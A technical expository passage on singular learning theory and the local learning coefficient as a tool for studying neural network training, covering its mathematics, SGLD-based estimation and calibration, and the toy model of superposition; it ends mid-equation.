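# The local learning coefficient and other instruments built from singular learning theory

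## Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian learning behaves in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, founded it around the turn of the century, and its central quantity, the learning coefficient, remained largely theoretical for two decades. Neural networks are models of this kind, and since 2023 researchers have used a local version of the coefficient to study them during training. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined for a particular setting of a network's weights. It measures how much room there is to change the weights without raising the error, and it is lower when there is more room. Researchers estimate it at intervals during training and divide training into stages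 according to how the estimate rises, falls and levels off. These stages are of interest only if something inside the network changes along with them. Checking this requires a separate account of what the network computes, which mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, provides.

### Loss, posterior and redundant parameters

A statistical model assigns probabilities to data, and the probabilities depend on its parameters, which in a neural network are the weights and biases. We write w for the whole list of parameters and d for their number. The loss on a data point is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average of this loss over a sample of n points, and the population loss L(w) is its average over the distribution that produces the data. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual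 losses in deep learning, both fit this description.

Ordinary training looks for a single w with low loss. Bayesian learning keeps a probability distribution over all of them. It starts from a prior φ(w) and after n data points arrives at the posterior, which is proportional to

exp(−n Lₙ(w)) · φ(w).

As n grows, the posterior concentrates where the loss is low, in a way that depends on the shape of the low-loss region. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the predictions change, to second order, as w moves in each direction, and it is positive definite when they change to that order in every direction. A model that fails either condition is singular. In a regular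 model, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best parameter and narrows as n grows.

A neural network fails both conditions. Consider a hidden unit with the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs on and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Each unit therefore gives a curve of equivalent parameters. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses this symmetry to show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector. Other redundancies exist only at some parameters. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value. These redundancies are more interesting because they make some solutions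 more degenerate than others within the same network. Mixture models, hidden Markov models, matrix factorisations and Boltzmann machines are also singular, as Watanabe (2022) points out in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*.

### The coefficient as a volume exponent

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss. Draw a small ball around it, choose a tolerance ε, and measure the volume V(ε) of those parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Watanabe proved that, as ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

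V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m a positive integer called the multiplicity, and λ a positive rational number. The exponent λ is the LLC at w*. When m is 1 the logarithmic factor drops out and the volume is simply proportional to ε^λ. Watanabe's original learning coefficient is the same exponent taken over the whole parameter space, and algebraic geometers know it as the real log canonical threshold.

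Three losses in two parameters show how the exponent works.

- **w₁² + w₂².** The parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- **(u + v)².** Only the sum of the two parameters matters, as when two weights multiply the same input. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount costs nothing. The low-loss set is a strip along the line u + v = 0 whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length depends only on the ball. Its area goes as ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
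- **w₁²w₂⁴.** The loss vanishes along both axes, and the low-loss set is a cross that is fatter along one axis than along the other. In the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, its area works out at 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4.

Dividing the tolerance by 10,000 shrinks the disc's area 10,000-fold, the strip's 100-fold and the cross's only about tenfold. Lau and colleagues express this in terms of information, as the λ additional bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error is halved. Watanabe lists rules that make such cases quick to compute. A loss equal to a single variable raised to the power 2k has coefficient 1/(2k). When losses in separate variables are summed, their coefficients add, and when they are multiplied, the product has the smaller coefficient. The disc's coefficient is therefore 1/2 + 1/2, and the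 cross's is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4.

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 at every minimum. Near a minimum, the loss is a sum of d squares with positive coefficients c₁ to c_d, so the low-loss set is an ellipsoid whose half-axes are each proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by √(c₁···c_d). λ is the exponent of ε, and the curvatures affect only the constant. If d′ directions curve quadratically and the loss is exactly flat along the rest, λ is d′/2, which is why Murfet and colleagues interpret 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

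Counting the directions in which the loss curves, using the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), can give the wrong coefficient when a direction is flat to second order but not truly flat. At the origin, w₁² and w₁² + w₂⁴ have the same Hessian, with one positive eigenvalue and one zero. The first has coefficient 1/2 and the second 3/4, because the quartic direction also confines the parameters, though more loosely than a quadratic one would. For w₁²w₂⁴, the Hessian at the origin is zero, so a count of curved directions gives 0, but the correct coefficient is 1/4. Measures of flatness that use the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant are undefined in these examples, because the determinant is zero. Merely rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can also change these measures. Such rescaling leaves the LLC unchanged, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies volumes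 by a bounded factor, which alters c but not the exponent.

A small experiment by Murfet and colleagues shows that the learning coefficient can be far below half the parameter count in a real network. They used a two-layer ReLU network with 21 parameters and data generated by a network of the same architecture. Half the parameter count is 10.5, or 8 after discounting the directions known to be flat, but their estimate of the learning coefficient from posterior samples was about 0.56. The second decimal means little, and the theorems do not strictly cover ReLU networks, because their loss need not be analytic. However, a nearly identical network with a smooth activation gave the same result.

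The LLC, which papers often call a measure of complexity, measures how precisely a given architecture's parameters must be set to get a given result. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/16 when the true function is the lookup table and 1/2 when it is the identity. By this measure the table is the simpler function, because this model can implement it with a less precise value of w. Whether the LLC tracks simplicity in any wider sense is an open question for neural networks.

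### Free energy and internal model selection

The coefficient matters for learning because it fixes how much of the posterior a region of parameter space can hold. Define the free energy of a region as minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, before normalisation:

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

with the integral running over that region only. A rough argument gives its size. Parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, since the exponential crushes them. What is left is the factor exp(−nL(w*)) times roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy formula, which Watanabe proved in full:

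Fₙ = n Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms.

In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models. This penalty can be far too large for a singular model such as a deep network, whose λ may be far below d/2. Murfet and colleagues remark that anyone using the criterion would almost never choose a deep network, because d is so large. When we average predictions over the posterior, λ also determines the expected loss on new data, which exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n.

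Now take two regions of the same model. Region A has the higher loss and the lower coefficient; region B fits better and is less degenerate. Leaving out the lower terms, the difference in free energy is

F(B) − F(A) = n·ΔL + Δλ·log n,

where ΔL is negative and Δλ positive. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm. So for small n region A can hold most of the posterior, and for large enough n region B must. The balance tips where n/log n = Δλ/|ΔL|. Suppose B's loss is lower by 0.01 and its coefficient higher by 2. The ratio is 200, which puts the critical sample size near 1,460. Because weights go as exp(−F), the change is abrupt: at 1,000 data points A outweighs B about 45 to 1, and at 2,000 B outweighs A about 120 to 1. Watanabe's theory calls such a jump a phase transition of the posterior, and the principle behind it is known as internal model selection.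 If B had both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, and no handicap in the bounded terms, A would never have been ahead and there would be nothing to jump from.

The formula is exact only as n goes to infinity, but the argument compares regions at a finite n, where the bounded terms can shift the crossing. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the trade-off on a toy autoencoder in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, and say that theory alone may not settle whether the comparison is valid for a given system. The proofs also assume that all optimal parameters give the same predictions and that there is a bound on how much the log-likelihood varies. Both assumptions hold when the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear whether they are reasonable for real data.

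The largest gap is that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves a single w downhill on small batches of data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper that argues for using the theory in AI alignment, acknowledges that SGD need not end where the posterior concentrates. In practice, researchers take a saved copy of the weights from some point in training and treat its neighbourhood as a small Bayesian model, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the local Bayesian model. This makes it possible to estimate the LLC at that point, but it does not by itself explain why SGD should move in the order that free energy suggests.

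### Circuits, ablation and induction heads

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's modern form to the "Circuits" programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers ablate it: they replace its output with zero or with its average and measure how much the predictions worsen. The best-known circuit in language models consists of attention heads, the components that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones in a transformer. For example, when "Ada" appears in a text that earlier contained "Ada Lovelace", the circuit makes "Lovelace" a more likely prediction for the next word.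 A previous-token head in an early layer records at each position which word came just before. An induction head in a later layer then attends to the position whose record is "Ada", which holds the word "Lovelace", and raises the probability of that word. If the previous-token head is ablated, the induction head has no record to match. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022 and found that they form within a short window of training, which made them an obvious test for any method meant to detect structure as it forms. However, ablation shows only that a component matters, not what it does, and Barez and colleagues consider it unresolved whether current methods provide a complete understanding of any model.

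### From Watanabe's theorem to a research programme

Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in a 2001 paper on what he called nonidentifiable learning machines. The set of optimal parameters can cross itself or come to a point, and no quadratic approximation of the loss holds near such singularities. Watanabe handled them with resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates after which the loss minus its minimum is locally a product of even powers, like the third example above, which gives the exponent directly. Watanabe set out the full theory in a 2009 book. In 2013 he published a criterion for estimating the free energy by sampling, and in 2018 he published a second book.

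Finding the right coordinates by hand is hard, and exact coefficients are known for only a few families of models, such as reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation. For general three-layer networks with smooth activations, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on the coefficient. Computing the coefficient of a language model by hand is impractical.

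The 2020 paper by Murfet and colleagues brought the theory to deep learning researchers. It also listed what was missing: an account of how SGD relates to the posterior, a treatment of true distributions that the model cannot represent, and any way to estimate the coefficient of a modern network. In July 2023, after a first summit of singular learning theorists and alignment researchers, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published a research proposal. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposed understanding a finished network by following the steps in which its structure forms, and compared this approach to embryology. An estimator for the coefficient followed in August.

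The proposal records what its authors expected before they had measurements from transformers, when the only case they had worked through by hand was the toy autoencoder. They conjectured that most of what deep learning papers loosely call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in the theory's sense. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in these transitions to make them the organising principle of interpretability. They also expected the learning coefficient to detect them. They did not specify how many transitions to look for or at which training steps, so a wide range of later results could count as confirmation.

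The proposal described several ways the programme could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with induction heads forming in one but almost everything else developing gradually. They might be too numerous to sort through, or so large that each involved most of the network. The structures they produced might also be too isolated from one another to explain the whole network. The plan allowed six months for a first round of checks, which would detect transitions in networks with known circuits, including induction heads, and compare the transitions with those circuits. In a later review of the proposal, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical approaches to alignment, called it one of the most interesting agendas in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be central. Kosoy thought that explaining generalisation mattered more, and that the theory still needed to connect ideal Bayesian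 inference to SGD and explain what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models.

In October 2023, four people founded Timaeus, a research organisation, to carry out the programme with about $145,000. By February 2025, Timaeus considered three basic predictions of the theory verified: networks learn in stages, the stages correspond to specific structures in the training data, and changes in local geometry reveal them. The first and third are recognisably the same as in the 2023 proposal, but the second has changed. The proposal had matched transitions to structures inside the network, such as circuits, which are different from the patterns in the data that they exploit.

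## How the coefficient is estimated and calibrated

Lau and colleagues built their estimator by rearranging the free energy formula. For a small region around a minimum w*, with free energy F, dropping the smaller terms gives

λ ≈ (F − n Lₙ(w*)) / log n.

The loss at w* is easy to compute. F is much harder, because its integral runs over every parameter of the network and is restricted to a small ball around w*. The estimator used on real networks replaces the ball with a softer constraint and the integral with an average loss, then approximates that average with a sampler that needs little compute. Each of these steps adds error, and these errors largely determine how far one can trust a curve of LLC estimates over training.

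### From free energy to an average loss

In place of the ball, Lau and colleagues use a Gaussian penalty on distance from w*, which acts as a tether. They sample from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

The number γ sets how strongly the tether pulls samples back towards w*, and β is an inverse temperature. At β = 1 the data have the same weight as in ordinary Bayesian learning, and smaller values let the samples reach higher losses. Statisticians call this kind of distribution a tempered posterior.

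In place of the integral, they use the criterion that Watanabe published in 2013, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). Watanabe proved that the average of n Lₙ(w) over the posterior at β = 1/log n agrees with the free energy in its leading terms. The volume law shows why an average loss can do this. When the multiplicity is 1, the volume of parameters with excess loss below K is proportional to K^λ, so the density of parameters at excess loss K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβK), and the mean of K under the product is λ/(nβ). The average of n Lₙ is therefore n Lₙ(w*) + λ/β, which matches the free energy when 1/β = log n. Solving for λ gives the estimator:

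λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

If small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the estimate is low. The factor nβ in front cancels the nβ in λ/(nβ), so in theory any large enough nβ gives the same estimate. Later papers often set nβ by hand.

Watanabe's theorem does not quite cover this construction, because it assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region, whereas a Gaussian tether penalizes distance without limiting it. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the tethered version has the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they have no proof and do not know the exact conditions. Even where the theorem holds, the random error is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which shrinks very slowly as the number of data points n grows. With a million data points and a coefficient λ of 1,000, it is about 6.

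### One run of the sampler

Exact sampling methods need the loss over the whole dataset at every step, which is too expensive for modern networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, needs only a small batch. It resembles SGD with added noise. For the distribution above, each step is

w ← w + (η/2)·[γ(w* − w) − nβ·∇L_b(w)] + noise,

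where L_b is the loss on the current batch, η is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each coordinate. One estimate then goes as follows.

1. Load the checkpoint w* and compute its loss.
2. Start the sampler at w*. Draw a batch, record its loss at the current w, and take the step above.
3. Repeat the second step hundreds or thousands of times. The recorded loss climbs at first and then levels off.
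4. Discard the losses from the climb and average the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

Researchers usually run several such chains and average them. Each step costs about as much as a step of training.

The step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain does not spread out in time and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, the estimate comes out too high or the numbers overflow. To choose it, Lau and colleagues compute the probability that a stricter sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, would have accepted each step, and they recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They also warn that the estimate can be far too low if the loss trace is still rising, even gently. In a small ReLU network, their SGLD estimates agreed with those of the stricter sampler for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points.

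Some error remains even after a chain has settled, because finite steps change the distribution it settles into. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) leaves the size of this bias open. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates it for the one-parameter loss u², whose coefficient is 1/2. The chain gives 0.526 with the step size used in most of the paper's experiments and 0.556 with twice that step size.

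Plain SGLD also works poorly when weights have very different scales. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the true LLC unchanged but makes the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, so the sampler needs impractically small steps. Lau and colleagues got the same estimate over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling only after setting a separate step size for each group of weights by hand. Preconditioned samplers automate this by adapting each weight's step size to its recent gradients.

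### Calibration on deep linear networks

The best way to test an estimator is on a model whose coefficient is already known. For networks of realistic size, this means deep linear networks. A single matrix can compute anything such a network can, so many of the network's parameters are redundant. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. For example, a network of ten layers, each a 100-by-100 matrix, has 100,000 parameters. A regular model of that size would have a coefficient of 50,000. If the function to learn is an invertible matrix, the network's coefficient is 5,000, and adding layers doesn't change it.

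Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 random deep linear networks, with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters, and compared their estimates of the coefficient with the values given by Aoyagi's formula. The estimates were close to those values at every scale, even when the sampler started from a minimum found by SGD instead of a constructed one, which is closer to how researchers use the estimator. They had to tune the sampler separately for each size of network.

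However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among a network's optimal parameters, and the LLC at a randomly chosen optimum may be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the comparison was therefore with a lower bound. Their benchmark uses optimal parameters whose exact LLC they can compute. Some are the most degenerate optima of networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Others are more typical optima, for which they can compute the exact LLC only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters.

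The benchmark is needed because no theorem guarantees that these samplers work. Proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient does not grow too fast far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates the usual assumptions when N exceeds 1. Other results suggest that a chain with a fixed step size may diverge on such a loss if it moves far enough from the minimum. The samplers nonetheless give good local estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call explaining why "an open theoretical problem".

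Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Each gave estimates that were right on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs at those step sizes diverged. Two adaptive versions, with the per-weight scaling of the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run. They prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are obvious. When its step size is too large, the estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude. When they estimated the coefficient for single attention heads in a four-layer language model, plain SGLD could instead give plausible but wrong estimates.

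The errors also depended on how degenerate the optimum was. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical optima and too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers were too high at typical optima and closer to the true value at the most degenerate ones. This matters for studies of training, which compare checkpoints that may differ in degeneracy. In these experiments both errors exaggerated the difference between more and less degenerate optima, so they would distort a curve of estimates over training but not reverse its direction.

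Deep linear networks also leave out degenerate losses such as w₁²w₂⁴, which are flatter than quadratic in some direction. The LLC of a deep linear network is always half the number of independent constraints that the data place on the weights near the optimum. The omitted losses have an LLC below that value. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore caution against extrapolating to other models. The benchmark does not test the cases in which the LLC differs most from a simple count of constraints.

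### A comparison with compressibility

No exact value is available for a language model, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for a second quantity that should rise and fall with the LLC. They chose the precision to which one can round a network's weights before its predictions suffer. Suppose we round all d weights to a grid with spacing h. Each grid cell has volume h^d, and the region with excess loss below ε has a volume of roughly ε^λ. If the cell may be no larger than the region, the finest grid needed has h^d = ε^λ, which takes

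(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. The number of bits should therefore grow in proportion to the LLC. The argument is informal, since a cell can have a smaller volume than the region and still stick out of it.

They tested this on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 and compared the bits it needed with the LLC estimate. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98 or more. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations gave a looser relationship, which flattened late in the training of the largest model. When they removed attention heads at random, the results were too erratic to compare.

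An R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues also plot the number of rounding levels against the training step, and the curves look much like those against the LLC estimate. Any other quantity that climbed steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility. The result does rule out an estimator that returns only noise at this scale, but it doesn't show that the estimate follows compressibility when the two depart from their common trend. Such a departure would mark a new stage of training.

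The settings also differ greatly from those used in the calibration. For the largest model, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of only 100 steps, which still took about three and a half hours on one H200 GPU. They set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. They describe β = 1/log n as the only principled choice but could not get stable estimates with it. They acknowledge that changing β changes the result, although in theory β should cancel.

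### What the estimate counts at a finite temperature

A quadratic loss shows what these settings do. Suppose that the loss rises by ½μu² along each direction u, with a curvature μ that may differ between directions. Write τ for nβ and r for the width of the tether, so that γ = 1/r². The tempered posterior is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(τμ + 1/r²) in each direction. Multiplying the average rise in loss by τ and adding up the directions gives the formula that Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use as their reference:

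λ̂ = ½ · Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ).

A direction contributes almost 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is far above 1/(τr²) and almost nothing if it is far below. Every curved direction contributes 1/2 to the true LLC, however small its curvature. For example, if three directions have curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0, the LLC is 1. At τr² = 1,000, the two curved directions contribute 0.50 and 0.45, so the estimate is 0.95. At τr² = 10, they contribute 0.45 and 0.05, so the estimate is 0.50.

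In the calibration on large deep linear networks, with a million data points and γ = 1, τr² was about 72,000. In the Pythia experiments it was 30/300, or 0.1. By the formula, directions with curvatures well below 10 then contribute little, and in proportion to their curvature. In that regime the estimate is approximately ½τr² times the sum of the curvatures, so it can rise because the loss has become steeper, even if degeneracy has not changed. The accuracy that Lau and colleagues found on deep linear networks does not carry over to such settings. Loosening the tether raises τr², but SGLD may then leave the region in which the model's predictions stay the same, as Ji and colleagues report for a billion-parameter model.

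*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) proposes to correct for temperature by repeating the estimate at several values of nβ, plotting the results against 1/log(nβ), the expected rate at which the bias shrinks, and extrapolating the line to 1/log(nβ) = 0. The samples must stay near the checkpoint and still move freely across the chosen range of nβ, because larger values reduce the bias but make the chain slower to explore. The correction can matter a lot where low-loss regions cross. For u²v², a loss with multiplicity 2 and a coefficient of 1/2, Cai's exact formula gives 0.43 at nβ = 10,000 with a tether of width 2. Getting within 0.01 of the true value would require an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

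### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not one, because the loss is still falling. The procedure still returns a number there. If the sampler moves downhill from the checkpoint, the average sampled loss can fall below the starting loss, which makes the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues list this as a known failure. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes negative estimates as expected in practice, because the optimiser may not reach an exact minimum.

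Cai derives the size of the effect for a pure slope, a loss that changes linearly with gradient g and has no curvature. The tether and the slope together give a Gaussian distribution whose centre lies a distance τr²‖g‖ downhill from the checkpoint. The average loss there is lower by τr²‖g‖², and multiplying by τ gives

λ̂ = −τ²r²·‖g‖².

With the Pythia settings, a gradient of length 1 would subtract 3 from the estimate. When the loss also curves, the curvature's contribution can hide this reduction, so a positive estimate does not prove that the checkpoint is close enough to a minimum.

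Cai's alternative doesn't need the loss at the checkpoint, because it uses the variance of the loss, which doesn't change when a constant is subtracted. Under the density K^(λ−1)·exp(−nβK) from the derivation above, the excess loss has mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)². Multiplying the variance of the sampled loss by (nβ)² therefore gives an estimate of λ, as Toru Imai proposed in 2019. But the loss on a small batch also varies with the choice of batch, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies this noise. Cai evaluates several fresh batches at each point the sampler visits, estimates the noise from the spread between them, and subtracts it. In a test on u² with artificial noise, the estimate was 6.83 without the correction and 0.58 with it, against a target of 0.55 that includes the effect of the step size.

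Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and applied three versions of the estimator to the same checkpoints. The averages over the five networks were as follows.

| Epoch | Average loss minus checkpoint loss | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, noise subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

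At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Without the correction, the variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks. With the correction, it reached a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28% to 39%. The standard estimator, in the first column, was negative until epoch 8 and had no such turning point. A researcher looking for stages would divide the same training runs differently depending on which column they used.

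A slope still affects the variance, which on a pure slope gives +τ²r²‖g‖², the same quantity as before with the opposite sign. Much of the large value at epoch 1, when the networks were still learning fast, may therefore come from the gradient.

### Trusting the order and not the values

Researchers who use the estimator on real networks usually defend it only for comparisons. Lau and colleagues say they cannot calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, because nobody knows its true LLC, but they find the estimates useful for comparing networks that differ in only one respect. If the errors in two estimates are similar, their order will be right even if both values are wrong. A curve of estimates over training would then be reliable about when the LLC rises and falls, but not about its actual value.

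Their ResNet18 experiments support this. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, while varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum, and repeated each setting five times. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached zero training loss, so training loss alone could not distinguish those runs. The estimates ordered the runs as one would expect from a measure of complexity, but the experiments did not check them against known values.

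Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether the estimates ranked each pair of deep linear networks in the same order as the exact coefficients. The adaptive samplers preserved the order over a wider range of step sizes than the others, in some cases at step sizes too small to give accurate values. This is the best evidence for the defence, but the test was fairly easy. Among networks with about 10 million parameters, for instance, the width ranged from 500 to 2,000, so many pairs had very different coefficients. Each estimate also started from an exact optimum. Neighbouring checkpoints of a training run may have much closer coefficients, and they are unlikely to be optima.

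The quadratic formula shows how the estimates can rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose one network has a single curved direction, with curvature 1, and another has three, each with curvature 0.01. Their LLCs are 0.5 and 1.5. At τr² = 1,000 the estimates are 0.50 and 1.36, which is the right order. At τr² = 10 they are 0.45 and 0.14, which reverses it. The defence holds only if the errors are similar across the networks being compared, but curvature and gradient can both change considerably during training.

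One check that takes little compute is to repeat the estimates with different tethers and see which features of the curve persist. Cai used four tether widths. The corrected variance at epoch 40 ranged from 65 to 840 depending on the width, but the early fall appeared in all 20 combinations of network and width, and the later rise in 19. The curve's shape was therefore far more stable than its values. Cai then subtracted the part of the variation in loss that the gradient at the checkpoint accounts for, and on average the later rise disappeared at every width. So although the order of the readings was reproducible, it is unclear whether it ranked the checkpoints by degeneracy.

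## A toy autoencoder, and the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a network small enough that they could draw its solutions in the plane and work out the LLC exactly for some of them. They checked whether the posterior jumps from one solution to another at the sample size that the free energy formula predicts, and whether gradient descent, which involves no posterior, moves between the same solutions. The posterior jumped at roughly the sample size they expected. Gradient descent visited the same solutions but never made that particular jump.

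### Six features in two dimensions

The network is a version of the toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It takes in six numbers, compresses them to two and tries to reconstruct the six. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, only one of the six inputs, or features, is active at a time. Each feature is equally likely to be the active one, and its value lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. For an input x the network returns

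ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b is a list of six biases. That makes 18 parameters. The loss is the squared error, summed over the six outputs and averaged over inputs.

Each column of W is an arrow in the plane representing one feature. When feature i is active with value x, output j is the ReLU of x times the dot product of arrows i and j, plus the bias of output j. The network should return x at output i and zero everywhere else. Two arrows at least a right angle apart do not interfere, because their dot product is zero or negative and the ReLU removes it. At most four arrows in the plane can all be this far apart. Four arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a square, with zero biases, therefore reconstruct four features perfectly and ignore the other two, for a loss of 1/9, or about 0.111.

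With a fifth arrow, some neighbours must be less than 90 degrees apart, so each feature leaks into its neighbours' outputs. Negative biases suppress the small leaks but also reduce the correct output, and longer arrows make up for that reduction. The best regular pentagon has arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28, while the hexagon has arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. In the hexagon, a feature with value 1 produces 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each neighbour's, and a feature's own output is zero when its value is below about 0.35. The hexagon still has the lower loss, because the pentagon leaves out one feature.

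Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons, which they call k-gons, are critical points of the population loss, where the gradient is zero. For six features they catalogued 18 families of critical points but did not claim that the list was complete. The families include variants of the plain polygons. An unused feature can have a bias of 1/12, the feature's average value, so that the network always outputs that number for it. Each feature with this bias lowers the loss by 1/144. A corner of the square can also be dead, with a bias so negative that its output is always zero, which raises the loss by 1/18.

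### Counting free parameters

The table below gives the exact values for three of the critical points. The last column is half the squared length of the parameter vector, which affects the posterior.

| Solution | LLC | Loss | Half squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 5-gon with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

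At all three, every direction is either exactly flat or curves quadratically, so the LLC is half the number of curved directions. The loss depends on the arrows only through their dot products, so rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged. This rotation is the hexagon's only flat direction. The other 17 are curved, so its LLC is 8.5.

The pentagon has three more free directions than the hexagon, because the sixth arrow's two coordinates and the sixth bias can all change without affecting any output, as long as the bias stays negative and the arrow stays short enough. That leaves 14 curved directions and an LLC of 7. The hexagon fixes all three parameters, and each adds 1/2, so its LLC is 3/2 higher. The constant guess also adds 3/2 to the LLC, since it works only with the bias at exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow at zero.

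The squares lie at points where the loss is not analytic, so the standard theory does not directly apply to them, and Chen and colleagues used LLC estimates instead of exact values.

### The posterior's jump from pentagon to hexagon

Since the hexagon has the lower loss and the higher LLC, the posterior should jump to it from the pentagon as data accumulate. To predict where the balance tips at a few hundred data points, Chen and colleagues could not simply drop the bounded terms of the free energy. They approximated them by the effect of the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, a solution's free energy rises by half the squared length of its parameter vector, and the hexagon's longer arrows put it at a disadvantage of 2.75. For the pentagon they used the smallest possible value, with the sixth bias near zero. The two free energies are equal when

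−0.02055·n + 1.5·log n + 2.75 = 0,

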